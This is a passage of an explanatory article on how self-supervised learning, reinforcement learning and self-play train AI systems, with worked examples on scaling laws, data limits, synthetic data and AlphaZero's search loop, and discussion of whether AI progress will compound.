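# Self-supervised learning, self-play and reinforcement learning in AI: how they work and whether their gains will compound

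## Where the training signal comes from, and what it means for gains to compound

Self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning and self-play train an AI system without people writing out the right answer to every example. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data itself, as when the system learns to predict the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system makes attempts and receives a score for them, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Self-play is RL in which the opponent or task-setter is a copy of the system, or the same system in another role. These methods produced many of the best-known AI systems of the past ten years, including the Go program AlphaGo Zero, the GPT language models, and the "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

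None of these methods has to wait for people to label examples. Whether that will make their gains compound depends partly on what "compound" means, and it can mean at least four things, with very different consequences.

### What training changes, and what it costs

A neural network is a large formula that turns input numbers (representing a board position or a stretch of text) into output numbers (an estimate of who will win, or a probability for each possible next word). *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a standard design in which each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and uses a curve to squash the result to between 0 and 1. The weights are the network's parameters. Among Tesauro's backgammon networks that started with no knowledge of the game, the best had 40 internal nodes. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters.

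Training changes a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. Take a network with a single parameter, *w*, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2. If the loss is the squared error, it is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is −16, so raising *w* a little lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, training raises *w* by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. This method is called gradient descent. In a large network, it adjusts all the parameters at once, over many batches of examples. The first AlphaGo Zero run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions each, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. As Tesauro noted,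 gradient descent usually can't find the best possible parameters for a big network. It finds a set that no small change improves, which is often good enough.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in FLOP. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), contains a worked example. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs two operations per parameter on the way through the network, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the slopes afterwards brings the total to six. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

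6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The estimate leaves out the network's attention operation, which usually adds less than 10%. As of mid-2026, the largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A better algorithm or better data can also produce a more capable model with the same compute.

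### Three sources of signal

In the one-parameter example somebody had to supply the 6.

In supervised learning, the oldest approach, people supply the training signal by labelling examples with the right answers. The original AlphaGo began with 30 million positions from human expert play, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Silver and colleagues objected that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that even good data may limit how good a system can become by copying it. As some evidence of this limit, they trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Tesauro had already suggested a reason for such a limit. A program that imitates experts also learns their errors,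 and backgammon experts had abandoned many firmly held beliefs over the previous 20 years.

The data can also supply the answer itself. A model can be trained to predict the hidden last word of a page of text, with the hidden word serving as the answer. People wrote the text for their own reasons, and nobody has to annotate it, which makes enormous training sets affordable. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts GPT-3's data set at around 500 billion tokens and compares it with the about 6 million words that a young American child hears in a year. At that rate, the child would need tens of thousands of years to hear as much. However, the loss measures how well the model predicts what a writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right.

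The remaining source is a reward for the system's own attempts. Tesauro contrasted it with the "teacher signal" of supervised learning, which gives the correct output for every input. A reward is a single number for how well an attempt went, and it often arrives late. A human game of backgammon lasts some 50 or 60 moves, and the final result does not identify the move that lost it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The advantage of a reward is that nobody needs to know the right move, only how to score the outcome. For some tasks, a verifier such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a suite of software tests can do that automatically. When the score for a language model comes from a verifier, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). People can score the attempts instead, but that brings back much of the human labour.

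Self-play belongs under this last heading, since it is RL in which the program supplies its own opponent. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an early example, a program split into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula, so the opponent improved along with the learner. Alpha got a black mark for losing or falling behind, and after enough of these (usually three), the program made a drastic, arbitrary change to Alpha's formula to get it unstuck.

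| Method | Source of the signal | What people must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | A label on each example | The right answer, example by example |
| Self-supervised learning | A hidden part of the data | A large stock of existing text, images or other data |
| Reinforcement learning | A score for each attempt | Tasks, and a way to score attempts |
| Self-play | A score for a contest or task between roles of one system | Rules, and a way to score the result; no opponents and no example games |

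All of these methods depend on something people supply. Samuel gave his checkers program the rules, a list of features that might matter, and what he called a sense of direction. He programmed it by hand to treat having more pieces than the opponent as good. If he had reversed that preference, as he pointed out, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would have made it better at giving pieces away.

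He also saw that the approach would have trouble with many economically important problems, because it needs definite rules and those problems don't have them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made much the same point in a January 2026 interview for Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, saying the real world is "way messier" than a game.

### From checkers to reasoning models

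Samuel's program learned to play checkers better than Samuel in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. In the early 1990s, Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing itself from random starting weights. With some hand-made features added, it came within one point of Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games. AlphaGo, trained partly on human data and partly through self-play, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi, and MuZero learned without being given the rules, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Language models developed separately, through self-supervised learning. OpenAI's first GPT appeared in 2018. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal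 Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. The two lines of work came together in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which are language models trained further with RL.

By December 2026 such systems can carry out long pieces of expert work unaided. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the openly available model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and, without human input, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale; the previous record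 was 169. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI has a growing role in mathematics papers, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. AI companies also use the models in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and adds that no system can yet design and build its own successor.

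### Four things "compounding" can mean

Suppose a measure of ability is at 100, and a year's work raises it to 110. Here are four things that could happen next.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Outside inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking gains | 100 | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 118.75 | Constant |
| Bought gains | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | Five times more each year |
| Self-sustaining gains | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 146.4 | Constant |
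| Accelerating gains | 100 | 110 | 132 | 184.8 | 332.6 | Constant |

With **shrinking gains**, each round adds less than the one before. In the table, each gain is half the previous one, and the total never reaches 120. Gains can also shrink without the total having a ceiling. If each gain is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any level, but slowly. Ten rounds add 29 points, a hundred add 52 and a thousand add 75.

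**Bought gains** are steady because somebody keeps paying more for them. Year 4 in the table takes 625 times the starting compute, and if compute stops growing, the score stops rising. Recent history looks similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models arrived. For models without the reasoning stage the rate is 6 points a year, so a new training method can change how much a year of extra spending buys. The straightness of the line also partly reflects how Epoch built the index, because nobody can show that the step from 160 to 174 is the same size as the step from 100 to 114.

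**Self-sustaining gains** continue at the same percentage rate with the same chips and staff. They compound like interest in a bank account, so at 10% a year, ability doubles in a little over seven years. For this to happen, earlier gains have to help produce later ones, for instance because better models do more of the research, and that help has to keep pace with the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

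**Accelerating gains** come at a rising rate. In the table, the growth rate doubles each year, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make the idea plausible, but this overstates what AlphaGo Zero did. Its stronger play produced better training games, which made it better at Go. It got no better at building Go programs, because the learning algorithm, network design and chips stayed as the engineers had set them.

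Growth can accelerate with or without reaching infinity in a finite time. If ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years, and ability reaches infinity by the end of them. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by the number of the doubling), growth still outpaces any exponential, but ability stays finite at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent economic modelling makes the infinite case look easier to reach than it is. That case requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero, which cannot happen while every trip includes a training run lasting weeks.

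The loop in which AI helps build better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term doesn't specify which row of the table applies. Ord deliberately uses it for everything from gains that fizzle out to gains that explode. Axios uses it for models that keep learning after their training ends. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* defines it more strictly: the loop is closed, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and no friction builds up. Its author expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met and progress to look closer to linear than exponential. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, notes that capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and treats whether to expect an acceleration as an open question.

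It will take time to answer that from results alone. The four rows are identical after one year, and after two years bought and self-sustaining gains differ by only one point. The difference between those two is in the last column, so rapid progress while compute grows fivefold a year is weak evidence that gains are feeding further gains. A score above the trend, such as Claude Fable 5.2's, could be an early sign of acceleration or the result of an ordinary good year, and Bogaart and colleagues call that score just one data point. The following sections test each method against the four rows, looking at both inputs and results, starting with next-word prediction, the method that has used the most text.

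## Learning by predicting text: how pretraining works and what limits it

Pretraining is the first long stage in making a language model, and it consists almost entirely of predicting the next token given the text so far. For years, more compute has led to predictably better results, but pretraining also consumes text faster than people write it.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a model is training on the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", with each word counted as one token. The model has a fixed vocabulary, which in DeepMind's Chinchilla models holds about 32,000 tokens. After reading "The", the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives each token a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. It does the same after "The capital", after "The capital of",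 and so on. During training, the network makes all these predictions at once, and it is designed so that each prediction uses only the words before the one being predicted.

The loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.61. With some made-up but plausible probabilities, the sentence looks like this:

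| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The capital | of | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| The capital of | Peru | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| The capital of Peru | is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The capital of Peru is | Lima | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The average, 2.70, is the cross-entropy loss. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here about 15. The model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4.

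Gradient descent then uses the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score. For the right token, the slope is *p* − 1. For every wrong token, it is that token's probability. If the model had given "Lima" a probability of 0.02, the slope would be −0.98, and training would raise its score sharply. At 0.8, the slope would be −0.2, and training would raise the score much less. The slopes pass back through the network to all the parameters that produced the scores.

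### Facts and skills that nobody labelled

A model can learn that Lima is the capital of Peru without anyone marking "Lima" as the answer to a geography question. Suppose a model had learned only that a capital city should come next, and gave 50 capitals an equal chance. Its loss on the last token would be 3.91 instead of 0.22, and the average for the sentence would rise from 2.70 to 3.43. Training can remove that extra loss only by changing the parameters so that "Peru" raises the probability of "Lima".

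The same goes for skills. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, a model has to add up the lines above it. It could memorise the invoices in its training text, but that wouldn't help with new ones, and pretraining uses most text only once or twice. Learning to add lowers the loss on both old and new invoices.

The Chinchilla model, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), shows how much a model can learn by predicting text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Guessing gets 25%, the average human rater got 34.5%, and experts average 89.8%. The model was given five solved examples before each question and had no training on the exams. It also answered 73.2% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA test without being able to look anything up. Much better models exist now, but most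 have gone through later training stages, so Chinchilla is a cleaner example of what prediction does by itself.

Because the loss is an average over tokens, early progress comes mostly from learning common patterns. A fact that matters for one token in a billion hardly affects the loss, even if getting that token wrong has serious consequences. Much of a model's specialised knowledge is probably learned late in training, when the loss improves only slightly, so small differences in the numbers below may still matter.

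### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. It is above zero because the same text can continue in many ways. Even a perfect predictor couldn't be certain which country will follow "The capital of". The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite text.

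Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so ten times the compute allows √10 ≈ 3.16 times as many parameters and tokens. The second term then falls to 0.056 and the third to 0.118, which lowers the loss by about 0.07, to about 1.86.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the vector graphics of a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The 2022 formula fitted these points badly, partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed.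 The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 1.863 |

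With the new constants, the floor on the loss is higher, and a tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 instead of 0.072. The estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the third decimal place means little.

A difference of 0.053 in loss can noticeably affect what a model can do. One good comparison is between Chinchilla and DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, which used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The refitted formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, just 0.026 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. The two models also differed in their optimiser and slightly in their data, so the gap in loss may not explain all of the improvement.

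The refit supports the paper's practical advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended growing the model and its data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their published constants implied about 70, but the refit gives about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw in the original paper, whose reported parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same network designs. They redid the fit under three interpretations of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time.

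This advice corrected an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much text. They shrank the step size on the same schedule however long the run was, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. After the correction, pretraining needed much more text.

### Steady percentages at rising prices

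In the refitted formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. That part of the loss falls from 0.157 to 0.104, 0.069 and 0.046 down the table. It follows a power law, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor always removes the same percentage of it. Halving it takes about 50 times the compute, and halving it again takes a further factor of 50.

Compute for frontier models has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate that would cut the removable loss by about a quarter every year. If a lab instead added the same amount of compute each year, so that its runs used one unit, then two, three and four, the cuts would shrink from 12% to 7% to 5%, so steady progress requires compute to grow exponentially.

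Pretraining therefore belongs in the "bought gains" row of the previous section's table, though even that slightly overstates the gains, because they shrink when measured in loss instead of percentages. Benchmarks may show a steadier rise, since a given drop in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. Either way, the formula has no term for a better model making the next one cheaper to train. A better model could have that effect only by changing the formula's constants, through better algorithms or better data.

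### How much text people have written

The 1,000-times row of the table needs 44 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how many tokens the indexed web holds in *Will we run out of data?*, and have since revised their forecast with data up to 2024. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, each with some 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they simulated the uncertainty in each number, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

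Much of this text is poor, and they judged that 10% to 40% of it is usable after removing duplicates. But a model can read good text more than once, which they estimated multiplies the stock by three to five. These adjustments roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Data sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

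Training on the whole stock at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used for Grok 4. Data needs grow only with the square root of compute, so a compute-optimal run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the stock. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will be enough to use the whole stock in just under three years.

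Many developers use more text than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. Small models cost less to run, so a company that expects to serve many users may train one on far more text than that. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained at close to 100 times the recommended ratio. If frontier models were trained at five times that ratio, the stock of text would run out about a year sooner.

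Finding more human text wouldn't help for long. Private messages and closed social platforms might hold another couple of quadrillion tokens, but using them all would raise serious privacy and legal problems and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is even less promising. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

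### Reading the same text again

The easiest way to stretch a limited dataset is to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how much repeated tokens help. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes (epochs) over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

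They fitted a formula in which repeated tokens gradually lose value. If *U* is the amount of unique text and *R* the number of repetitions after the first pass, the data is worth

D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, which is nearly as good as fresh text. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 times the unique data, and forty are worth 14.9 times. The total never exceeds 16 times, no matter how many passes the model makes. This pattern fits the "shrinking gains" row, with a ceiling that applies even with unlimited compute.

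The ceiling may be lower than that. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with both a single pass over the same text and a single pass over fresh text. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh data, which agrees with the earlier result. But repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones at about five epochs for models trained near the 20-to-1 ratio, and at about ten epochs for models trained at 300 to 1. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text produced a worse model than the single pass did. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't produce that outcome because it never gives a repeated token a value below zero.

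Larger models can train on the same text fewer times before they stop improving. When Chai and Xiong trained models on a fixed billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For half a billion unique tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, compute beyond that point raises the loss however it is split between parameters and epochs. Their models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so the exact numbers may not apply at that scale.

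They also kept one training recipe throughout, and the recipe matters a lot. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used much stronger weight decay, a constant pull on the parameters towards zero that discourages memorisation, and found that the best setting was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models and combined their predictions. With more epochs and larger models as well, these methods matched their baseline's loss with 5.17 times less data. A single model, eight times smaller than the ensemble and trained to copy its predictions, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. If a factor of five held at the frontier, it would cover a little under two years of growth in data sets at the historical rate. It is very uncertain whether it would, because they measured it at 200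 million tokens.

### Do larger runs still pay, or is it the data?

A direct test would repeat a frontier run with ten times the compute and change nothing else. Public data on released models can't replace this test, because every new model also comes with new algorithms and new data. The available evidence suggests that pretraining is still improving, but that compute may not be the main reason. The best models without a reasoning stage have kept gaining about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Yet a post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, which presents its author's views and not the organisation's, notes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. This suggests that labs found other ways to improve their models, though larger runs might also have helped.

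The author's candidate is data. Researchers measure "algorithmic progress" by how much less compute each year's models need to reach a given level of ability. Multiplying actual compute by the accumulated saving gives effective compute. Published estimates of the annual saving range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's guess is about tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold.

A tenfold saving every year seems too high given how the algorithms have changed. Almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, so the total saving would have to be about a millionfold. The two networks look fairly similar. DeepSeek-V3 activates only part of its network for each token and handles attention and word positions differently, but it is hard to see how such changes could produce a millionfold saving.

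The post, which credits the researcher Beren Millidge for the argument, proposes that most of the saving came from better training text. Early models trained on messy web pages. Developers now filter those pages, tune the mix of sources, and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want the model to do. They spend billions of dollars on data, which suggests that improving it works. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

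*It's All Training* (2026) reports a more controlled test of three 600-million-parameter models, identical except for their data. One learned from a synthetic corpus called SYNTH, another from English Wikipedia and the third from educational PDFs. The SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, even though the other two had extra training on how to answer such questions. Repetition doesn't explain the gap, because the PDF model made only 1.2 passes over its data and did no better than the Wikipedia model, which made about 17, probably too many. Data alone can therefore account for large differences in performance, at least in small models.

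The Epoch author has two doubts about the data explanation. First, some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Second, distillation makes training look more efficient than it is, because researchers usually count the small model's compute but not the teacher's.

A rival explanation is that a few old inventions save more computation as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is 6.3 times more efficient than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000, most of it from two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio. On this account, much of the measured progress in software is due to growth in compute. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five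 orders of magnitude below the scale of the extrapolation.

The author thinks both explanations are partly right, but they have different implications for whether gains will compound. Efficiency gains that appear only at larger scale stop when compute stops growing, so they still depend on buying more compute. Data could in principle keep improving without bigger runs, especially if models can make the data themselves.

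### Models that train on model output

OpenAI alone was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, a public archive of part of the web. If models could learn as much from this generated text as from human text, the shortage of training text would end.

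The best-known argument against training on model-generated text is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They used it to write a continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, then trained the next model on those continuations, and so on for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept no real text after the first generation, but the damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of it each time.

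Sampling explains much of the decline. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions some rare fact, and a model writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, in which case the next model can't learn it from them. Rare material keeps dropping out and isn't replaced, so each generation's output is less varied than the last. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a simple case, where each bell curve is fitted to samples from the previous one, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. Their language models probably lost variety faster than necessary, because the team generated text by searching for highly probable continuations.

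Models trained on earlier models' output got worse in an experiment that discarded the real text, which no developer has a reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested adding each generation's output to the existing data, using small models and a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the existing data, the smallest model's loss rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When the output was added instead, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start. The amount of text didn't explain the difference, because the loss still rose to 2.18 when the model was trained on purely synthetic stories in a set as large as the combined data.

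They also worked out why, for a chain of simple linear models. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so 100 rounds produce 100 times as much as one. If the data accumulates, the noise from round *i* is diluted to 1/*i* of its size and adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the error after one round. But when they trained image models on faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses became rare.

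So collapse is avoidable, but that is far from showing that a model can improve by training on its own output. In a side experiment using a fifth of the stories, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that repeating the real text helped more than adding the model's own writing. Training on the real text plus three generations of synthetic text gave a loss of 2.28, while three passes over the same real text alone gave 1.99.

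### Rewriting text instead of inventing it

Developers have had more success with generated text that rephrases existing web pages. As *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes, early synthetic data came from prompting a large model to write new material from what it had learned. In the newer approach, a small model rewrites a web page, for example as questions and answers or as a clear lesson. The facts come from the page, so the output stays about as varied as the web itself.

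Training on synthetic text is now a normal part of pretraining. The start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, rewriting models and source texts by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination, then used the best recipe to produce a data set of 486 billion tokens.

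Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) measures how much synthetic data helps, using more than 1,000 trained models. At the larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text, and textbook-style synthetic text by itself was worse in many areas.

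That seems to conflict with *It's All Training*, in which the fully synthetic model won easily. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different things. The Meta researchers measured loss, which depends on how well a model predicts all kinds of text, including the messy kinds that a textbook leaves out. The other team measured correct answers to questions. A synthetic corpus can skip whatever doesn't help with those questions, so how well a model trained on it scores depends on whether the measure covers what was skipped.

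Filtering also helps. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a system that trains its rewriting models with RL, rewarding text that is high in quality, faithful to the source, and helpful to the model in training. The researchers gave models of up to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the recommended amount of human text. SynPro's rewrites helped 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition, and the output didn't collapse. The two larger models beat versions trained on the full amount of fresh text.

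These gains are large, but so far there is little sign that they compound. The rewriting models had presumably been trained on far more text than the small models they were helping, so some of their knowledge may have ended up in the rewrites despite the reward for faithfulness. There is no model trained on far more text that could do the same for a frontier model. For the gains to compound, a stronger model would also have to write better training text than a weaker one, and the Meta researchers found that increasing the generator's size beyond about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily improve the text. Rephrasing seems to help models learn more from human text without adding much new information to it.

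Adding a model's outputs to its training data requires a way to tell which outputs are right. Villalobos and colleagues noted that synthetic data had shown the most promise in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are relatively easy to check. In games, the rules determine the result, so no separate check is needed.

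## Self-play in games: why it reached superhuman level, and the conditions it needed

AlphaGo Zero and its more general successor, AlphaZero, started from random parameters and reached superhuman level within days or hours. As they got stronger, their games against themselves became better training data, which made them stronger still. This feedback loop stops at perfect play, and often earlier, and it depends on conditions that few tasks outside games meet.

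### The AlphaZero loop

Both programs use one neural network with two outputs. Given a board position, it produces a probability for each legal move, and a value, *v*, that estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It explores hundreds of continuations, using the network to choose which ones to look at and to judge where they lead.
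2. It plays a move that the search favoured, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules give a result, *z*.
3. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities towards the search's preferences, and its value towards *z*.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Each simulation in the search walks down the tree of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions found so far below that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried:

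U = k × (network's probability) × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

With *k* set to 1, the search might look like this after 100 simulations:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The next simulation tries B. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates that position once, and the result is added to the average for every move on the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. If A gets 64 visits, B gets 720 and C gets 16, the search's preferences, π, are 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02. The network initially ranked A highest, but looking ahead showed that B was better.

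Say the player to move goes on to win, so *z* is 1, and the network's estimate was 0.1. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss as

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the value, here 0.81. The second is the cross-entropy used in pretraining, except that the target is the search's move probabilities instead of the true next word. Here it is 1.17. The third is a small weight decay term. Without it, the loss is 1.98.

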